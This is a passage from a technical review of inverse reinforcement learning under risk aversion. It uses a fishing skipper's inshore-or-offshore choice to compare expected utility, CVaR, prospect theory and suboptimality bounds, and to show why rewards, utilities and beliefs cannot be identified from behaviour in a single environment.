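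Coherent risk measures are harder to use when choices are made in sequence. Suppose the skipper has an even chance of landing 9 before she reaches the harbour, and in the morning she chooses the plan with the best CVaR at 80 per cent for the whole day. If she always goes inshore, the CVaR is 7.375. If she goes inshore after landing 9 but offshore after landing nothing, it is 8. This second plan is the best because every total she could reach after landing nothing falls within the worst 80 per cent of outcomes, which CVaR averages. But if she recalculates in the harbour after landing nothing, the gamble is worth only 3.75, so she goes inshore instead.

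Singh and colleagues avoid this conflict by applying the measure one stage at a time, from the last stage back to the first. The plan then stays consistent, but the agent's objective is generally no longer the CVaR of the total return.

### Two driving studies

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach with a simulated driving game. Ten participants used a joystick to follow a leader car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the simulation picked one of five speed settings for the leader at random. The participants knew the settings but not their probabilities, and a timer showed when the next change was due.

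Some participants fell back just before each change and then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout. To model them, Majumdar and colleagues first inferred each driver's costs from the periods after a change, when there was no uncertainty. They then started with an envelope of all possible distributions and used each observed manoeuvre to remove those that the driver could not have been guarding against. They trained the model on one minute of driving and tested it on another.

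The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten drivers. It reduced the error by about 30 per cent in the best cases, but by around 5 per cent or less for three of the eight. For one driver the error doubled, from 5.6 to 11.6, after the method inferred an envelope that covered almost every possible distribution. Because of that driver, the two models' average errors are nearly equal, at 5.85 and 5.96.

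Singh and colleagues ran another ten-driver test as a follow-up, with a steering wheel, pedals and a more realistic simulator. They estimated the costs and the envelope together, and let the modelled driver look ahead to two of the leader's manoeuvres. This time, the risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all ten drivers, by 2.6 to 22 per cent. For the driver with the largest gain, both models inferred similar cost weights, which suggests that the improvement came from the treatment of uncertainty.

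The same driver shows why the envelope is hard to interpret. The leader braked 30 per cent of the time, but the inferred envelope put the probability of braking between about 50 and 85 per cent. Participants had to learn the odds by watching, and since the true value lies outside that range, the driver may have misjudged them. An envelope can't separate a mistaken belief from a cautious attitude. Both studies also compared the coherent model only with a risk-neutral one, so they don't show that it is better than a curved utility of the total.

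### Prospect theory

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point y₀. The value function that Ratliff and Mazumdar describe as the most common one is

v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and

v(y) = −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses.

When both exponents lie between 0 and 1, people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. If k₋ is larger than k₊, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The full theory also replaces the probabilities with decision weights.

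Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated that both exponents are 0.88 and that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Under their estimates, an even chance of a gain gets a decision weight of about 0.42. If the skipper's reference point is an empty hold, the sure 4 is worth 4^0.88 ≈ 3.4 and the gamble is worth 0.42 × 10^0.88 ≈ 3.2. She goes inshore because of the decision weight. With a weight of 0.5, the gamble would be worth about 3.8, and she would go offshore despite the slight curve of the value function.

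Changing the reference point can reverse the skipper's choice. If she thinks of 10 as a normal day's catch, going inshore means a certain loss of 6, while going offshore means a loss of either 10 or nothing. The same estimates give values of about −10.9 for inshore and −7.7 for offshore, so she gambles. A learner that doesn't know what catch she expected could therefore mistake her reluctance to fall short of it for a taste for risk.

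Ratliff and Mazumdar build the value function into a model of learning. Their agent compares each outcome with its current estimate of what the action is worth, and applies v to the difference. In the simplest version, the value z of a gamble Y is the number that satisfies

E[v(Y − z)] = 0,

with y₀ set to 0. The estimate itself thus acts as the reference point, and gains above it exactly balance losses below it. With the same exponents and loss factor, but no decision weights, the skipper values the gamble at 2.85 and goes inshore. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to z, so past earnings drop out, as they do under exponential utility.

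This flexibility makes the model harder to estimate. The learner may need to find two exponents, a loss factor, a reference point and the decision weights as well as the reward. In Tung and colleagues' pedestrian simulation, the extra parameters made predictions worse when the teacher was risk-neutral. The curve also becomes infinitely steep at the reference point when the exponents are below 1, which causes numerical problems. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift the curve slightly to keep its slope finite.

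### Caution as suboptimality

A learner can avoid modelling risk altogether by allowing the demonstrator to fall short of the best expected return. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator a maximum shortfall ε and keep every reward that satisfies

best achievable expected return − demonstrator's expected return ≤ ε.

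With several demonstrators, the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. The paper doesn't discuss risk aversion, but the method applies to any kind of shortfall.

Under the true catches, the skipper chooses an expected return of 4 when she could have had 5. An ε of at least 1 therefore keeps the true reward among the candidates, whereas a learner that assumes exact optimality would reject it. The learner also doesn't need a model of why she falls short.

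ε is hard to choose because the expected return lost through caution depends on the gamble. In the earlier example, the skipper takes a sure 4 over a one-in-ten chance of 399, which lowers her expected return by 35.9. A bound of 1 would exclude the true reward there, but with a bound of 36 the learner could infer almost nothing about her choices in the harbour. Kim and colleagues' guarantees depend on bounds that never exclude the true reward. The condition also limits only the size of the error, not its direction, so the learner can't predict that she will avoid the next gamble.

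Kim and colleagues show that adding demonstrators can only narrow the set of candidates, and that covering many states and actions can make up for the lack of a near-optimal demonstrator. But if all the demonstrators are cautious, they are likely to avoid the same places and so won't provide this coverage.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a bound. Under the exponential choice rule with the true catches, a risk-neutral skipper goes inshore less than half the time, however noisy she is. If the record shows a skipper going inshore every morning, a learner using this model can fit it only by changing the reward. Kim and colleagues similarly criticize maximum-entropy IRL, a standard noisy model, for tending to assign a higher reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it isn't optimal.

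### The harbour gamble under each model

The table applies each model to the original choice and then to the case in which the skipper has already landed 9.

| Model | Gamble offshore | Sure 4 inshore | Choice | Choice with 9 already landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 4 | Offshore | Offshore |
| Square-root utility of the return | 1.58 | 2 | Inshore | Offshore |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.2 | −0.57 | −0.45 | Inshore | Inshore |
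| CVaR, worst 80 per cent | 3.75 | 4 | Inshore | Inshore, if she recalculates in the harbour |
| Prospect theory, 1992 estimates | 3.2 | 3.4 | Inshore | Offshore if her reference point is still 0, inshore if it has moved to 9 |
| Expected return with a permitted shortfall of 1 | 5 | 4 | Either | Either |

Each row uses different units, so numbers can only be compared within a row. Every model that represents caution directly predicts that the skipper will go inshore in the original case, so her choice there can't distinguish between them. Watching her for more mornings in the same harbour wouldn't help, but watching her in environments where her earlier catch or the stakes vary could.

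### Rabin's objection to expected utility

Singh and colleagues reject expected utility partly because of a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000, which shows that mild caution over small stakes implies absurd caution over large ones if people maximise expected utility. In Rabin's best-known example, a person would, at any level of wealth, turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If that person maximises expected utility with a concave U, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

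A rough version of the argument starts from the rejected small bet, which implies that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. Because U is concave, a dollar is then worth at most 10/11 as much to someone $110 richer as to someone $100 poorer. If this holds at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh with every $210 gained. Even an infinite gain is therefore worth no more than $2,310 would be if every dollar kept its present value. As wealth falls, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth with every $210 lost, so a loss of $1,680 outweighs any gain. Rabin's more careful calculation lowers this loss to $1,000.

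The objection is especially strong against exponential utility. Past winnings don't affect an exponential agent's choices, so an agent that refuses the small bet once refuses it at every level of wealth. Refusing it requires a to be about 0.0009 per dollar, and an agent with that value would also refuse any 50-50 bet that risked losing about $760 or more, however large the possible gain.

One reply is that people may not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth refuses it only if they have less than about $551, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But this doesn't explain why richer people are cautious about small bets.

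Another reply is that people may judge a bet on its own rather than as part of their total wealth. Lazzati and Metelli's model is compatible with this because it measures the return from the start of each run. The demonstrator can then be cautious about $100 in one task without the absurd consequences for a task worth thousands. But the learner then has less reason to expect the same U to hold in tasks with very different stakes, which makes U less useful for prediction.

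CVaR avoids the problem because the caution it implies doesn't grow with the stakes. An agent that averages the worst 80 per cent of cases refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin flip, but it will risk $1,000 for any gain above about $1,667. But it also refuses to risk $1 to win $1.10, and most people may be less cautious than that with so little money.

### What favours each model in practice

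A utility of the total return suits tasks in which the demonstrator tracks a running total, such as a day's earnings or a remaining budget. The learner needs a record of that total and a reward measured in the same units across environments. It can then use a single utility curve even when the odds or the available actions change. This is the only model here that lets the demonstrator be cautious at first and bolder later without a separate assumption about her reference point.

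The main advantage of exponential utility is its simplicity. It has only one parameter and needs no record of past rewards, so it is a sensible first check on whether risk matters. It is most reliable when the possible returns stay within a narrow range, because the inferred value of *a* can lead to absurd predictions at larger stakes.

Coherent risk measures are most useful when a few bad outcomes dominate the decision, or when the demonstrator may not have known the odds. CVaR has a single parameter with a clear meaning. A general envelope can represent many more attitudes but needs more data. Singh and colleagues used eight parameters to describe the envelope for only four manoeuvres.

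Prospect theory is best suited to a record with both gains and losses around a visible reference point, such as a sales target or the price someone paid. If the reference point is unknown, the learner can explain almost any single choice by moving it. The probabilities should also vary enough to estimate the decision weights.

A suboptimality bound is useful when the main goal is to avoid ruling out the true reward and there is independent evidence of how much expected reward the demonstrator might give up. Predicting whether she will accept the next gamble requires a model that represents her caution directly.

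## What demonstrations in a single environment leave undetermined

Whichever model of caution a learner adopts, it must infer the reward, the utility function or both from the demonstrator's behaviour. Even perfect knowledge of her behaviour in one environment usually leaves many candidates that fit, and these can lead to different predictions of what she would do if the odds or the catches changed.

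### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose the demonstrator is risk-neutral and the learner doesn't know her reward. A zero reward fits any record if the learner assumes only that her policy is optimal. Under the exponential choice rule, however, a skipper with zero reward would head inshore half the time, so forty inshore mornings in a row would be strong evidence against a zero reward.

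The rule also turns choice frequencies into differences in value:

ln [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

If the skipper heads offshore 73 per cent of the time, the values of her two headings differ by 1. The values could be 5 and 4, or 105 and 104. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour reveals only these differences.

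Many rewards produce the same differences. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′).

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus Φ(s) to the reward for each visit to a state s, and subtracts the expected, discounted bonus of the next state from the reward for each action. This raises the value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the best action and the noisy choice probabilities stay the same.

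Kang states that, under the exponential rule with known transition probabilities and a known discount factor, two rewards lead to the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a shaping term. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) gives the same characterisation, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results from finite sets of states and actions to general ones. If the learner instead assumes exact optimality, the reward is more ambiguous, because the demonstrations show which action is best but not by how much.

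In the harbour where the bay earns 4, the shoal 10 and empty water 0, let Φ be −5 at the shoal, 5 in empty water and 0 elsewhere. These bonuses average zero, so nothing is deducted when the skipper heads offshore, and fishing in either offshore place earns 5 under the shaped reward. A risk-neutral skipper behaves the same way under the true and shaped rewards, because going offshore is worth 5 on average under both. If the chance of finding the shoal falls from 50 to 30 per cent, however, she stays inshore under the true reward, where the offshore trip is now worth 3, but still goes offshore under the shaped reward, where it is worth 5.

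The logarithm of the choice probabilities is an even stranger candidate. For a skipper who goes offshore 73 per cent of the time, it gives −0.31 for heading offshore, −1.31 for heading inshore and zero for fish. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it still gives the right difference in value between any two policies in the observed environment. Here the difference is 1, as it is between the true values of 5 and 4. A learner can therefore use it to compare policies at the existing odds without knowing the real reward, but not to predict how the skipper will respond to new odds.

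Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) in which this problem appeared in a simulated four-legged robot. A robot trained with an imitation method whose learned reward depended on the training dynamics failed completely when two of its legs stopped working. A method designed to separate the reward from the shaping term let the robot develop a new crawling gait. That method's guarantee holds only when transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Caution does not change the best policy when transitions are deterministic, so the guarantee helps little with a cautious demonstrator.

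Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang calls this a normalisation because the model can still represent any preferences over actions, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because the anchored reward will fit the observed behaviour whatever values the learner chooses for the anchors, but predictions for new environments may depend on those values. The data therefore can't show whether the values are wrong. An anchor is more credible when there is an outside reason for it. For example, readers of a serial can stop at any episode and earn no further reward.

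All of this assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator. Shaping preserves expected returns but can change their spread, and in the harbour example it turns the gamble between 10 and 0 into a sure 5. The square-root skipper refuses the gamble but would take a sure 5 over a sure 4, so the two rewards lead to different behaviour when U is curved. If the advance payment depended on the place she actually reached, each offshore run would still total 10 or 0, and shaping would not change her choice under any utility function. A learner that infers a reward under risk neutrality and adds risk aversion afterwards can therefore behave differently depending on which of the equivalent rewards it inferred.

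### The utilities that fit a known reward

Now suppose the learner knows the reward and wants to find U. Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set as every utility function under which the observed policy is optimal:

{U : E[U(G)] under the observed policy = the highest E[U(G)] under any policy}

If the skipper's utility U is scaled so that U(0) = 0, her choice of a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0 implies that U(4) ≥ ½U(10), so the ratio U(4)/U(10) is at least 0.5. The ratio must also be below 1, because U rises with the catch. A straight line has a ratio of 0.4, so her choice rules it out. Her choice is consistent with both the square root, which has a ratio of 0.63, and a curve with a ratio of 0.55.

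These two candidates predict different choices once the chance of finding the shoal rises to 60 per cent. The skipper then compares U(4) with 0.6U(10), so she stays inshore if U(4)/U(10) is 0.63 and goes offshore if it is 0.55. Both ratios come from ordinary utility curves, the first from raising the catch to the power 0.5 and the second from raising it to about 0.65.

Restricting the learner to one family of curves narrows the choice but still leaves many curves that fit. Any power utility with an exponent up to about 0.76 fits, and the thresholds already given for exponential utility and CVaR leave similarly wide ranges. Knowing the ratio exactly would not identify the family either. Exponential utility with *a* = 0.2 has almost the same ratio as square-root utility, but after landing 9, a skipper with square-root utility goes offshore, while one with the exponential utility stays inshore.

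Watching more mornings doesn't help if the skipper always makes her best choice, because she will repeat it. If her choices are noisy, how often she makes each one gives more information, but only relative to the amount of noise. Suppose she goes inshore 60 per cent of the time. A square-root utility curve explains this with a utility gap of 0.42 between her options. A curve with U(10) = 8.4 and U(4) = 4.62 has the same gap, but its ratio of U(4) to U(10) is only 0.55. As van der Laan and colleagues note for rewards, behaviour doesn't identify the scale of utility separately from the noise level.

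One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples shows how uneven the information from a single choice can be. One action has a 10 per cent chance of a return of 2, a 50 per cent chance of 1.5 and a 40 per cent chance of 1, which averages 1.35. The other has an 80 per cent chance of 1.5 and a 20 per cent chance of 1, which averages 1.4. If the demonstrator picks the first action, her utility must satisfy

U(2) − U(1.5) ≥ 2 [U(1.5) − U(1)].

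This rules out risk neutrality and every concave utility, since going from 1.5 to 2 must add at least twice as much utility as going from 1 to 1.5. But if U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, U(1) can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The demonstrator has shown that she is risk-seeking when her return is between 1 and 2, but she may be extremely risk-averse when it is lower.

A deterministic environment provides no information about U. Every increasing U ranks the largest certain return highest, so the feasible set is still the whole set of increasing utilities the learner started with.

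Even when outcomes are random, though, a skipper's choice may reveal nothing about U. If going offshore led to a catch of 10 or 5, every skipper would prefer it to a sure 4, since even the worse outcome is better. A choice reveals something about U only when different increasing utilities would lead to different choices.

### How the feasible utilities disagree

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner who picks an arbitrary utility from the feasible set can fail at three tasks: predicting behaviour in a new environment, imitating the demonstrator, and judging how much she would value a policy.

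The proof for prediction starts with two actions. The first gives a return of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and the second gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The demonstrator picks the first. With U(0) = 0, this shows only that U(1) ≥ U(0.25) + U(0.75). The proof then takes two utilities that satisfy this condition, both with U(0.25) = 0.01 and U(1) = 1.99 but with different values of U(0.75). It then changes the odds so that the second action gives a return of 1 with probability 30 per cent and 0 otherwise.

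| Expected utility | If U(0.75) = 0.02 | If U(0.75) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| First action, before and after the change | 0.505 | 0.748 |
| Second action, before the change | 0.015 | 0.500 |
| Second action, after the change | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Both utilities explain the original choice, but after the change the second action is better under the first utility, while the first action is still better under the second utility.

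Changing the rewards while keeping the probabilities the same can also distinguish between feasible utilities. In one example, two utilities differ only in the value they assign to a return of 1, which is 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second. After the rewards change, one action has an expected utility of 0.80 under both. The other has 0.81 under the first and 0.72 under the second, so the predicted choices differ. The two actions are nearly tied under the first utility, so even a smaller difference between the utilities could change the predicted choice.

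The problem with imitation arises in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy can fall short of the optimum by an arbitrarily small amount under one feasible utility and by at least 1 under another. In the skipper's gamble, with U(10) fixed at 10, U(4) can be anything from 5 up to just under 10. If the learner settles on 5.01, heading offshore lowers expected utility by only 0.01, and an approximate planner might treat the two headings as equally good. If the skipper's true value is 9.99, the same trip lowers her expected utility by 4.99. Behaviour cloning would avoid the problem in this harbour.

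Feasible utilities can also give very different values to the same policy. Lazzati and Metelli's proof has a pair whose values for one policy differ by 1. In the harbour, always heading inshore, which is the policy the learner has observed, is worth 5.01 under one candidate and 9.99 under the other. This makes ambiguity about U more serious than ambiguity from shaping. Shaping changes the values of all policies by the same amount and so preserves the differences between them, while those differences can vary from one feasible utility to another.

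The learner can judge policies in one environment without knowing the whole utility curve. If two utilities are close at every return the environment can produce, they give every policy a similar value. For the harbour, with U(0) and U(10) fixed, the learner only needs to find U(4).

These propositions show that failures exist but do not establish how common they are. Some of the utilities in the proofs are implausible, such as the one that stays near zero up to a return of 0.75 and then jumps to 1.99, and a learner could reasonably give such curves little weight. But a preference for smooth curves is not enough, because two ordinary power functions imply different choices about the 60 per cent gamble. The main problem is that the data are too narrow, since Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal behaviour in every possible environment would identify U uniquely.

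### Separating goals from the way of choosing

If the learner knows neither the reward nor U, it can infer even less from the harbour demonstrations. The curvature could be entirely in U, entirely in the reward, as the substitute rewards for the harbour showed, or split between them in many ways. For example, if the reward is the catch raised to the power 0.8 and U raises the return to the power 0.625, the utility of every trip is again the square root of its catch. The learner observes only the combined effect of the reward and U, so it can divide the curvature between them in any way.

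Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalise this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They define a "planner" as any rule that turns a reward into a policy, whether that rule is perfectly rational, cautious, forgetful or perverse. The learner observes only the policy and must infer both the planner and the reward. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy.

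For a skipper who always heads inshore, the possible explanations include:

- a perfect maximiser who gets a reward of 1 for heading inshore and 0 otherwise;
- a creature of habit who heads inshore whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero;
- a perfect minimiser who gets a reward of −1 for heading inshore and 0 otherwise.

The reverse of the true explanation also fits the behaviour. If the skipper wants fish and chooses sensibly, someone who hates fish and reliably picks the option she likes least would behave the same way. A learner that accepted the reversed explanation and then tried to serve the skipper's goals well would keep fish away from her.

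Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to choose the true goals over their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. In any correct pair, running the planner on the reward generates the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three explanations in the list, so each is at most a fixed amount longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs, which gives the opposite goals, also adds only a fixed amount.

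They also argue, less formally, that the true explanation of a person is probably more complicated than these alternatives, because it has to separate her preferences from her biases as well as reproduce her behaviour. The formal result is weaker. It shows that simplicity can favour the true explanation by at most a small fixed amount, which depends on the programming language.

The argument applies even if the learner knows the complete policy, so observing more behaviour isn't enough to answer it. The learner also has to restrict the possible planners and rewards. In the skipper's case, it could assume that her reward increases with the catch and doesn't depend on her heading, and that she maximises the expected value of an increasing U. These assumptions would rule out all three explanations in the list, as well as the fish-hater.

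Under those restrictions, data from several environments becomes useful because the learner can require the same reward and the same U to explain the demonstrator's choices in all of them. For example, the skipper's choices in environments A and B together rule out a straight-line U if rewards depend only on place and add up across days.

This reply accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's main point, that some assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, must come from outside the behavioural record. But evidence can still support these assumptions. The skipper sells her catch and complains when the hold is empty, which supports the claim that she wants fish. Such evidence is harder to find when the demonstrator's goals are less obvious, and the learner's conclusions then depend more on its assumptions.

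A learner could try to infer the planner from data instead of assuming its form. Lazzati and Metelli describe work by Shah and colleagues (2019) that represents the demonstrator's planner with a neural network. In principle this can fit any behaviour, including caution, but it needs many demonstrations, even from several MDPs. It also doesn't produce a simple utility function that someone could inspect or apply to another task. This flexibility makes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem worse unless something else restricts the reward or the planner.

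### Pessimistic beliefs

The skipper may also have ordinary goals and no aversion to risk, but be wrong about the odds. If she thinks the chance of finding the shoal is 35 per cent, she expects 3.5 from going offshore, so she takes the sure 4. A risk-neutral skipper makes the same choice whenever she thinks the chance is below 40 per cent.

Let b be the probability she assigns to the shoal. Her choice then shows only that

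U(4)/U(10) ≥ b.

If the skipper knows that b is 0.5, she must be cautious if she chooses to stay inshore. If she thinks b is 0.35, a linear utility is enough to explain that choice. If she thinks b is 0.7, she must be more cautious than the skipper with square-root utility. Her choice gives us only one inequality, which can't determine both her belief and her utility.

Rawat and Rust describe the general problem that behaviour alone doesn't determine the discount factor, the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs together. There are more unknowns than observed quantities. With ten states and two actions, for example, the demonstrations give ten choice probabilities, one for each state, but the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions alone involve 180 free numbers, nine for each of the 20 state-action pairs.

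Economists often avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate the beliefs from the record of what happened after each action. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. If the skipper is pessimistic, a learner that relies on that assumption will attribute the effect of her pessimism to the reward or to U.

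Changing the odds may not expose the error. Suppose a risk-neutral skipper always believes that the chance of finding the shoal is 63 per cent of its true value. She goes offshore once the true chance exceeds about 63 per cent, because she then believes it exceeds 40 per cent. The square-root skipper switches at the same point, so the two behave identically at all odds in this harbour. Accurate information, however, would change only the pessimist's behaviour.

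Moving the fish can distinguish a risk-averse skipper from a risk-neutral one with different beliefs. A skipper who averages the worst 80 per cent of cases acts as if the chance of the good outcome were 37.5 per cent. So does a risk-neutral skipper who believes that she has a 37.5 per cent chance of reaching the shoal. If the fish move from the shoal to the water that was empty, and both skippers know it, the risk-neutral skipper goes offshore because she thinks she has a 62.5 per cent chance of reaching them. The risk-averse skipper stays inshore because she gives extra weight to whichever outcome is worse.

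Beliefs are easier to recover when the learner knows the reward. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who inferred what professional tennis players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they restricted the form of the beliefs. Under expected utility theory, having only two final outcomes also helps, because maximising expected utility then means maximising the chance of winning, whatever the shape of U. Caution therefore can't explain the choice of serve, although it can explain choices in a harbour with three possible catches.

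Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every explanation that fits the data, so the learner can make them without knowing which explanation is right. If the chance of finding the shoal falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the skipper who already refused the gamble should refuse it again. This holds whether she is cautious or pessimistic, as long as she prefers the shoal to empty water and doesn't become more hopeful as the odds get worse. The explanations disagree when the gamble improves, so the learner then needs to know why she refused it.

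## Designing environments that separate risk aversion from reward

A learner that can only watch the skipper can learn only from the choices her harbour offers. If it can also change the odds, the catches or the routes, it can give her choices for which the remaining explanations of her behaviour predict different decisions.

Two earlier theorems suggest learning the reward first and U second. Lazzati and Metelli proved that U has no effect on the best policy in deterministic environments, so the skipper's choices there reveal only the reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem about Markovian rewards implies that a complete ranking of runs fixes the return up to scale and a constant. The learner can therefore find the reward in deterministic environments, then hold it fixed and use gambles to find U. Neither paper proposes this procedure, which is inferred from their theorems. It works only if the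 skipper's reward adds up over time and the same U governs all her choices.

### Learning the reward without chance

Suppose the bay is worth 4 to the skipper, the shoal 10 and empty water 0, and the learner has to infer these values. It offers her choices between routes that are certain to reach their destinations. Her choices between one-day trips show only that she prefers the shoal to the bay and the bay to empty water. To find out how much better the shoal is, the learner has to offer her choices between combinations of days.

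On two-day trips, she prefers one day at the shoal and one in empty water to two days in the bay, so the bay's reward is less than halfway from that of empty water to that of the shoal. On three-day trips, she prefers three days in the bay to one at the shoal and two in empty water, so the bay's reward is more than a third of the way. If the learner sets empty water to 0 and the shoal to 10, the bay's reward must be between 3.33 and 5. Four-day trips don't narrow this range, but on five-day trips she is indifferent between five days in the bay and two at the shoal with three in empty water, which puts the bay's reward at exactly 4.

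With trips of H days, the learner can compare the bay's position with every fraction whose denominator is at most H. Neighbouring fractions are at most 1/H apart, so with ten-day trips the learner can locate the bay to within 1 unit on a scale of 10, and often much more closely. Skalse and Abate's exact result requires endless runs. The choice of 0 and 10 as end points doesn't matter as long as all the trips last equally long, because a different choice would only relabel the horizontal axis of U.

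Longer trips can also separate curvature in the reward from curvature in U. In the earlier example, a reward equal to the catch raised to the power 0.8, with a suitable U, matched √G on every one-day trip. Under that reward, the bay is worth 3.03 and the shoal 6.31. The two-day and three-day choices are the same as before, so a learner limited to three days could not tell the two explanations apart. On five-day trips, however, the skipper now strictly prefers the bay, by 15.2 to 12.6.

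The skipper also has to believe that the catch on each route is certain. If she suspects that the "guaranteed" shoal may be empty, her caution affects her choices at this stage too. Impatience is easier to detect, because a skipper who discounts later catches will prefer the shoal on the first day and empty water on the second, rather than the reverse.

Asking people to compare finished runs can sometimes replace building deterministic environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two runs, corrections to a run, and emergency stops. They don't consider risk aversion, but comparisons are useful here because nothing uncertain remains in a finished run. A cautious person and a risk-neutral person with the same reward will therefore rank two finished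 runs the same way, apart from noise. Emergency stops are less suitable because someone who presses stop may be reacting to what could still happen.

However, narrowing down the reward takes many comparisons, since each one rules out only rewards that rank its two runs in the opposite order. One demonstration implies that the chosen behaviour beats many alternatives, so demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when Larian and colleagues allowed five queries of each kind. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most because they can cover any pair of runs.

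### Learning U from gambles

Once the learner knows the reward, it can offer the skipper a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability q and nothing otherwise. If U(0) = 0, she takes the sure 4 when U(4)/U(10) is greater than q and gambles when it is smaller. Each answer shows whether the ratio is above or below q, so the learner can choose the next q to halve the remaining range. For the skipper with U(G) = √G, the sure 4 has a utility of 2, and she answers four questions as follows.

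| Chance q of 10 | Expected utility of the gamble | Her choice | Possible values of U(4)/U(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | Sure 4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.37 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1.98 | Sure 4 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | 2.17 | Gamble | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

The first answer repeats her original harbour choice, which already ruled out the risk-neutral ratio of 0.4. After the fourth answer, if her utility is a power function, its exponent must be between about 0.41 and 0.51. Seven questions would determine the ratio to within 0.01.

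An imprecise estimate of the reward makes this result less precise. Suppose the learner has used only three-day trips and knows that the bay is worth between 3.33 and 5. A ratio of 0.65 then implies an exponent between 0.39 and 0.62, depending on the bay's true value. The learner can still tell that the skipper is cautious, but not exactly how cautious.

Earlier winnings can also distort the answers. If the skipper keeps 4 from the first question, she will gamble in later ones whenever q exceeds about 48 per cent, and the learner will underestimate her caution. The learner can avoid this by telling her in advance that only one question, drawn at random at the end, will pay out. Under expected utility theory, her best answer to each question is then the same as if it were the only one.

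The learner also learns little from these questions about the utility of other returns. Since U is increasing, U(7) lies between U(4) and U(10), and if the learner assumes that U is concave, U(7) must be at least 81 per cent of U(10). To estimate U(7) more precisely, the learner needs another series of questions with a sure 7.

### Testing the form of the model

The ratio alone doesn't show that the skipper maximises expected utility, because a CVaR skipper who averages the worst 61 per cent of cases would give the same four answers. The learner can tell these models apart by changing something other than q and finding the switching point again.

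One useful change is to divide both chances by five, so that the skipper chooses between a 20 per cent chance of 4 and a 10 per cent chance of 10. Under expected utility theory she compares 0.2 × U(4) with 0.1 × U(10), which is the original comparison at q = 0.5 with both sides divided by five. If she took the sure 4 in the original choice, she should take the 20 per cent chance of 4 now.

Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts that the skipper will switch. In the original choice, the sure 4 was worth 3.4 and the gamble 3.2. After the change, the decision weights are about 0.26 for a probability of 20 per cent and 0.19 for 10 per cent. The chance of 4 is worth 0.26 × 3.39 ≈ 0.88 and the chance of 10 is worth 0.19 × 7.59 ≈ 1.41, so the skipper picks the chance of 10. The preference changes because halving a certainty cuts its weight by more than half, while halving a 20 per cent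 chance cuts its weight by less than a third.

The next table gives, for each model, the probability of getting 10 at which the skipper switches to the gamble. The prospect-theory row uses the skipper's catch so far as the reference point, and the CVaR row assumes that the skipper recalculates in the harbour.

| Model | Against a sure 4 | Against a sure 4, with 9 already landed | Against a 20 per cent chance of 4 |
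|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| Square-root utility | 63% | 45% | 13% |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.2 | 64% | 64% | 13% |
| CVaR, worst 61 per cent | 63% | 63% | No preference up to 39% |
| Prospect theory, 1992 estimates | 55% | 55% | 4% |

The earlier catch distinguishes square-root utility from exponential utility, and the reduced chances distinguish exponential utility from CVaR. Without the last test, a learner would also misinterpret a skipper who follows prospect theory. It would treat her switching point of 55 per cent as U(4)/U(10), but her value function gives a ratio of only 0.45, and the rest of her caution comes from the decision weights.

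Suppose that in the reduced-chance test, a storm keeps the boat in port four days out of five. The skipper has to commit to a heading before she knows the weather, because if she waits until it clears, she faces the original choice again.

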